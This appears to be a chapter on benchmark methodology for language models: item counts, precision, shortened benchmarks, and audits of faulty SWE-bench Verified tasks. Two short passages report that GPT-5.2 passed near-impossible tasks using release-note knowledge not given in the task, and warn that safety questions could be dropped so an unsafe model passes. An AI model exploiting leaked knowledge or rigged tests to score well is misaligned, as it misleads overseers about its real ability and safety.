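Kardanova and colleagues also claim that using fewer items allows "a much deeper analysis" of the constructs behind them, most likely because experts can spend more time on each item. Suppose three experts each spend 20 minutes on every item, checking the answer key, the wording and whether the item belongs to its aspect. They need 300 hours in total for 300 items and 3,936 hours for 3,936 items, about two years of full-time work for one person. If they have only 300 hours between them for the larger set, each expert can spend about a minute and a half on an item.

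The larger number is the size of Kardanova and colleagues' own teaching benchmark, so their benchmark is not an example of the small, closely studied set they have in mind. Because they tested only one model, they also left its item statistics to a later article. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that the number of items "is not important itself" but their quality is.

The argument about time applies to experts reading items, but much less to item statistics, because their accuracy depends mainly on the number of models. If half of all models can solve an item, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of 6 percentage points with 66 models, the number Jiang and colleagues had for MMLU, and 14 points with 12 models. With one model, the developer learns only whether that model got the item right. Running one model several times, which Kardanova and colleagues suggest as another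 way to produce item statistics, shows how consistently that model answers but not whether the item separates strong models from weak ones.

A short test also makes item discrimination worse as a statistic, because it depends on the score on all the other items, which is less reliable when there are few of them. But a short test is easier to run on many models. Testing 72 models on 100 items takes 7,200 answers, while testing them on 3,936 items takes more than 283,000. The difference matters most when each item is a coding task that takes hours.

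### The cost in precision

With fewer items, the score is less precise. The table shows the standard error, calculated with the earlier formula, for a model that answers 70 per cent of items correctly, assuming the items are a random sample of their domain. The last two columns show the case where the developer divides the items equally among 16 aspects, as in the teaching benchmark.

| Items | Standard error of the total | Items per aspect | Standard error per aspect |
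|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6 | 18 points |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 19 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 62 | 6 points |
| 3,936 | 0.7 points | 246 | 3 points |

A hundred items are enough for a rough total, or for a reasonable estimate of one narrow skill if all the items test it, but not for a profile of 16 aspects. With six items per aspect, a model with a true success rate of 70 per cent will get half or fewer right about a quarter of the time, and all six right about one time in eight. Most of the peaks and dips in such a profile would be due to chance. The 88 school mathematics items that Fang and colleagues borrowed are an intermediate case, with an average of 22 items in each of four areas, so the standard error for one area is about 10 percentage points.

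Comparing two models is somewhat easier if both answer the same items, because the luck of which items were chosen affects both scores. Suppose one model scores 73 per cent and another 70, and on 15 per cent of the items exactly one of them is right. With 100 items, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, whereas it would be 6.4 if each model had answered its own random sample. But the three-point gap is still smaller than its standard error, and the test would need about 640 items for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error.

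### Cutting down a large benchmark

Some researchers have tried to get the precision of a large benchmark from a small subset of its items, mainly to save money. Running one model on the original HELM could cost more than $10,000. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a model's score on all of MMLU, about 14,000 items, from its answers to 100 of them.

They started with the stored answers of 395 models, using three quarters of the models to choose the items and the rest to test the result. From these answers they estimated how hard each item was and how strongly it depended on each of several abilities. They then sorted the items into 100 clusters with similar estimates and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. Each chosen item $j$ received a weight $w_j$ that reflected the share of the benchmark in its cluster. Their most accurate method estimates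 a new model's full score as

$$\hat{T} = \lambda\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,Y_j + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{T}_{\mathrm{IRT}}$$

where $S$ is the set of 100 items and $Y_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second part, $\hat{T}_{\mathrm{IRT}}$, uses item response theory to fill in the model's chance of success on every item it did not attempt. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives more influence to the real answers as the set grows.

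For newly released models, the estimates missed the full MMLU score by an average of 1.9 points. A random sample of 100 items would miss by about 3.7 points on average for a model scoring 70 per cent. Polo and colleagues found that random sampling, with equal numbers from each subject, would need more than 400 items to do as well. The short set is more accurate because it draws on earlier models' answers, which show which items models tend to get right or wrong together. It therefore saves work for each new model only after somebody has run hundreds of models on the full benchmark. The method will also be less accurate for a model that doesn't follow the earlier patterns, for example one that fails easy items and solves hard ones. Polo and colleagues recommend updating the chosen items with data from newer models.

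*metabench* (2024) reduced six popular benchmarks to less than 3 per cent of their combined size. In *Fluid Benchmarking* (2025), Ai2 chose items for each model based on its answers so far, as some computerised exams do for students. With BenchMIRT, Ai2 shortened benchmarks to a tenth of their length by keeping the questions that best separated stronger models from weaker ones, while preserving a mix of easy and hard questions. That still left about 3,400 questions, far more than most tests for people have.

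Much like Kardanova and colleagues, Bean and colleagues claim that, with better sampling methods, smaller, well-designed datasets can have higher construct validity than larger ones and cost less to run. Their only source for this is *tinyBenchmarks*, which supports the claim about cost but not the one about validity. In that paper, Polo and colleagues judged each small set by how closely it reproduced the score on the large one. By that standard a small set can at best equal the original, so their experiments could not have shown that it was more valid. Bean and colleagues may still be right about validity, but they need other evidence for it.

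### When short sets put models in the wrong order

An average error of two points can matter, because the models that people want to compare are often only two or three points apart. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a small set puts the better model ahead at least 80 per cent of the time. They call this the minimum detectable ability difference. Since guessing would be right half the time, 80 per cent is not a very strict standard.

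The study used stored results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and repeated each experiment 50 times with different splits of the models and items. With only 10 MMLU items, random selection could reliably rank only models at least 20 points apart. The clustering method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced this gap to 12.5 points, and the best method, Anchor Points, reduced it to about 3. Anchor Points also chooses items from clusters, but forms them using earlier models' confidence in the correct answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, even Anchor Points could reliably rank only models at least 6 points apart.

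The advantage of clever selection disappears as the sets grow. At around 250 items, random sampling did about as well as the other methods, and all of them could reliably rank models about two points apart. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its clusters had become too uneven. Nearly half the clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half the benchmark, so a few items had to represent very many others.

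Similar models are the hardest to rank. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models with about 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27 and 40 per cent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, and 51 per cent of the pairs were that close. With 1,000 items, most methods could reliably rank models 2 points apart, but 21 per cent of the pairs were closer than that.

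Rank correlations, which developers often report for their short sets, can hide this problem. With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, but on both benchmarks models had to be about 6 points apart to be ranked reliably. The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared, because a list with many weak and strong models is easy to put roughly in order even if close pairs are in the wrong order. Small sets also often identify the top model correctly but misorder those in the middle, because the top model is usually well ahead of most others, whereas a model in the middle has a similar score to many others.

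### How shortening can narrow the construct

All these studies treat the full benchmark as the ground truth. A subset can't cover geometry if the full benchmark has no geometry items, and if there are only a few, a method that selects items by their statistics can drop them all.

Suppose a hypothetical mathematics benchmark has 800 algebra items and 200 geometry items. Models' algebra and geometry abilities correlate at 0.5, and every item loads 0.6 on the ability it tests. An item's discrimination, measured as its correlation with the total score, is about 0.59 for algebra and 0.39 for geometry because most of the total comes from algebra. The geometry items still measure geometry as well as the algebra items measure algebra. A developer who keeps the 100 most discriminating items will therefore keep only algebra items.

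Suppose the construct is school mathematics, defined as half algebra and half geometry. The correlations with the original total and with the construct are then:

| Set | With the original total | With the construct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The 100 most discriminating items | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 50 algebra and 50 geometry items | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The short set that better reproduces the benchmark is the worse measure of school mathematics. A developer who checked only the first column would choose it and might never notice that the geometry was missing. The last row shows that Bean and colleagues' claim can be true, since 100 well-chosen items measure the construct better than the full 1,000. But choosing those items required a definition of how much geometry belongs in school mathematics, which could not have been worked out from the models' answers.

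The example is deliberately extreme. Clustering should lose less than picking the most discriminating items, because geometry items that behave alike will tend to form their own clusters, but it does not preserve the mix of subjects exactly. Polo and colleagues computed MMLU scores so that each of the 57 subjects counted equally. In their 100-item version, high school psychology, elementary mathematics and professional law carry the most weight. When they used a simpler method, clustering items by which models had answered them correctly, the subject weights were quite different. Items are chosen because they predict other items, whatever their topic, so a law question can stand for questions on biology. Readers should therefore not treat the few law items in such a set as a test of law.

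Selecting items that agree with each other has another drawback, which the psychometrician Jane Loevinger described in 1954 as the attenuation paradox. Random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test and anything else, so a more reliable test ought to be more valid. Developers can raise reliability by choosing items that correlate strongly with one another. If $n$ items all correlate $r$ with each other, the reliability of their total is

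$$\rho = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For 100 items, reliability is 0.92 when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.98 when $r$ is 0.3. When $r$ is 1, reliability is perfect, but every model gets either all the items right or all of them wrong, so the 100 items provide no more information than one item would. Past some point, making the items more alike increases reliability but reduces the information the test provides.

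Psychologists have long shortened questionnaires for people, and many have made similar mistakes. In *On the Sins of Short-Form Development* (2000), Smith, McCarthy and Anderson criticised developers for assuming that evidence for the long version also applies to the short one. They wanted developers to show that a short form still covers each part of the construct, and to have respondents take the two versions separately, because a lucky guess on a shared item raises both scores and makes the versions look more alike than they are.

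Studies of shortened benchmarks usually calculate the subset score and the full score from the same stored answers, so the subset's answers count towards both. This overlap hardly matters for 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, which make up less than 1 per cent of the full score, but it matters more for larger subsets. Ai2 found that half the questions often matched the full set even more closely than a tenth did, but some of that closeness is automatic because the subset makes up half of the full set.

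Ai2 also warns that a developer could use estimates of how informative each item is to remove the best safety questions. An unsafe model might then pass the remaining ones.

### Choosing items by content

The simplest way to protect coverage is to fix the number of items for each aspect before looking at any statistics. Polo and colleagues tested a version of this, drawing equal numbers of random items from each subject. It predicts the full score less accurately than their own method, but it keeps every subject in the set as long as there are more items than subjects. A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a quota for each cell of a blueprint and then picking the most informative items within that cell. This procedure could have produced the balanced set in the last row of the example. Adaptive tests also need quotas, because without them two models might receive different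 mixtures of topics, and their scores would measure different things.

Quotas need not match the proportions of the original. If a benchmark is 80 per cent algebra only because algebra questions were easy to find, the short version can correct this. The developer then has to give up the goal of reproducing the original score, which most of these studies use as a convenient test of success.

Search tools let people select items by content across several benchmarks. Someone who wants 100 items on a particular task could search for them with BenchBrowser, the tool from Diddee and colleagues, and could realistically read every result to check whether the items fit the intended use. But even a good selection method cannot supply missing items, so someone who needs a test of programming in Go, for example, will have to write most of it.

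### What a close look at 500 coding tasks found

SWE-bench Verified offers the best evidence on whether close analysis of a smaller set is worthwhile, because several groups have examined the same 500 items. OpenAI created it from the larger SWE-bench by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that the engineers considered clear and solvable. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

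Removing bad items from SWE-bench also narrowed what the benchmark measured. Brand and Denain explain that the original version already favoured small, isolated bugs because it included only accepted fixes that came with changes to a project's tests. The reviewers then removed problems with unclear descriptions, including some that a programmer with more context could have solved.

The engineers who vetted the items rated 39 per cent of the tasks as trivial changes that would take under 15 minutes, and expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. The original fixes for the trivial tasks changed an average of five lines of code. Some of the time estimates may be too low. When METR asked engineers to do four of the trivial tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and Brand and Denain do not know how familiar those engineers were with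 the code.

Brand and Denain also found that scores vary with the *scaffold*, the program that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands when it works on a software project. DeepSeek reported a score of 57.6 per cent for its R1-0528 model with one scaffold, but the same model got 33 per cent with the tools that Epoch AI used. Readers comparing models have to check that the scores were obtained with the same scaffold. Somebody choosing a complete coding product may not mind the difference, because the scaffold is part of what they are buying.

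### Two estimates of the faulty items

In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty. Of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved, they inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid. They then applied this rate to other tasks that few systems had solved.

Eight months later, OpenAI published its audit of 138 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The percentages in the audit correspond to these numbers of tasks:

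| Result | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow, so they reject working solutions | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide, so they check for things the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

One task with overly broad tests came from the mathematics library SymPy. The original programmer had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often failed even when they fixed the problem described.

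Even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no faults, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. This is well above Brand and Denain's estimate, although they describe their standard as strict. OpenAI used a larger sample and more reviewers, which probably explains part of the difference.

If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn fairly was 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, so a model that still failed about a fifth of these small repairs might have had little room to improve. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it referred to a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not.

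This is good evidence that analyzing fewer items more closely finds more faults. Three engineers had approved each of the 500 tasks in 2024, and reviewers found the faults only when more people spent more time on fewer tasks. OpenAI also used the models' answers to decide where to look. Expert review and item statistics work better together than alone.

Removing the faulty tasks would reduce precision only slightly. For a model that scores 70 per cent, the standard error would rise from 2.0 points with 500 tasks to 2.2 with 418. Ensuring that the remaining tasks had the same mix of projects and difficulty would be harder. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs 484 of the tasks, which it chose because they work on its computers, not to exclude the tasks OpenAI criticised.

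OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. A test that accepts bad solutions makes a task easier, so such a task would rarely have entered the audit. METR instead reviewed solutions that had passed and found problems that the tests had missed. To find both kinds of fault, a developer needs to examine successes as well as failures.

Epoch AI has also studied OSWorld, a benchmark meant to test whether models can operate a computer as people do, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Many of its tasks don't require this, because a model can complete them by typing commands or writing a short program. Other tasks depend largely on guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. A high score is therefore partly evidence of skill at programming or at interpreting requests. A person can discover this by working through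 the tasks, but not from the benchmark's name or total score.

After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. This time an automated pipeline first analysed the models' attempts and flagged tasks that were likely to be faulty. If such tools work well, reviewers can concentrate on the flagged tasks, and checking a large benchmark will no longer take thousands of hours of expert time, which would weaken the case for small sets. But the pipeline can only flag faults it can detect, and the three language models used to check the school science benchmark missed problems that a teacher then found.
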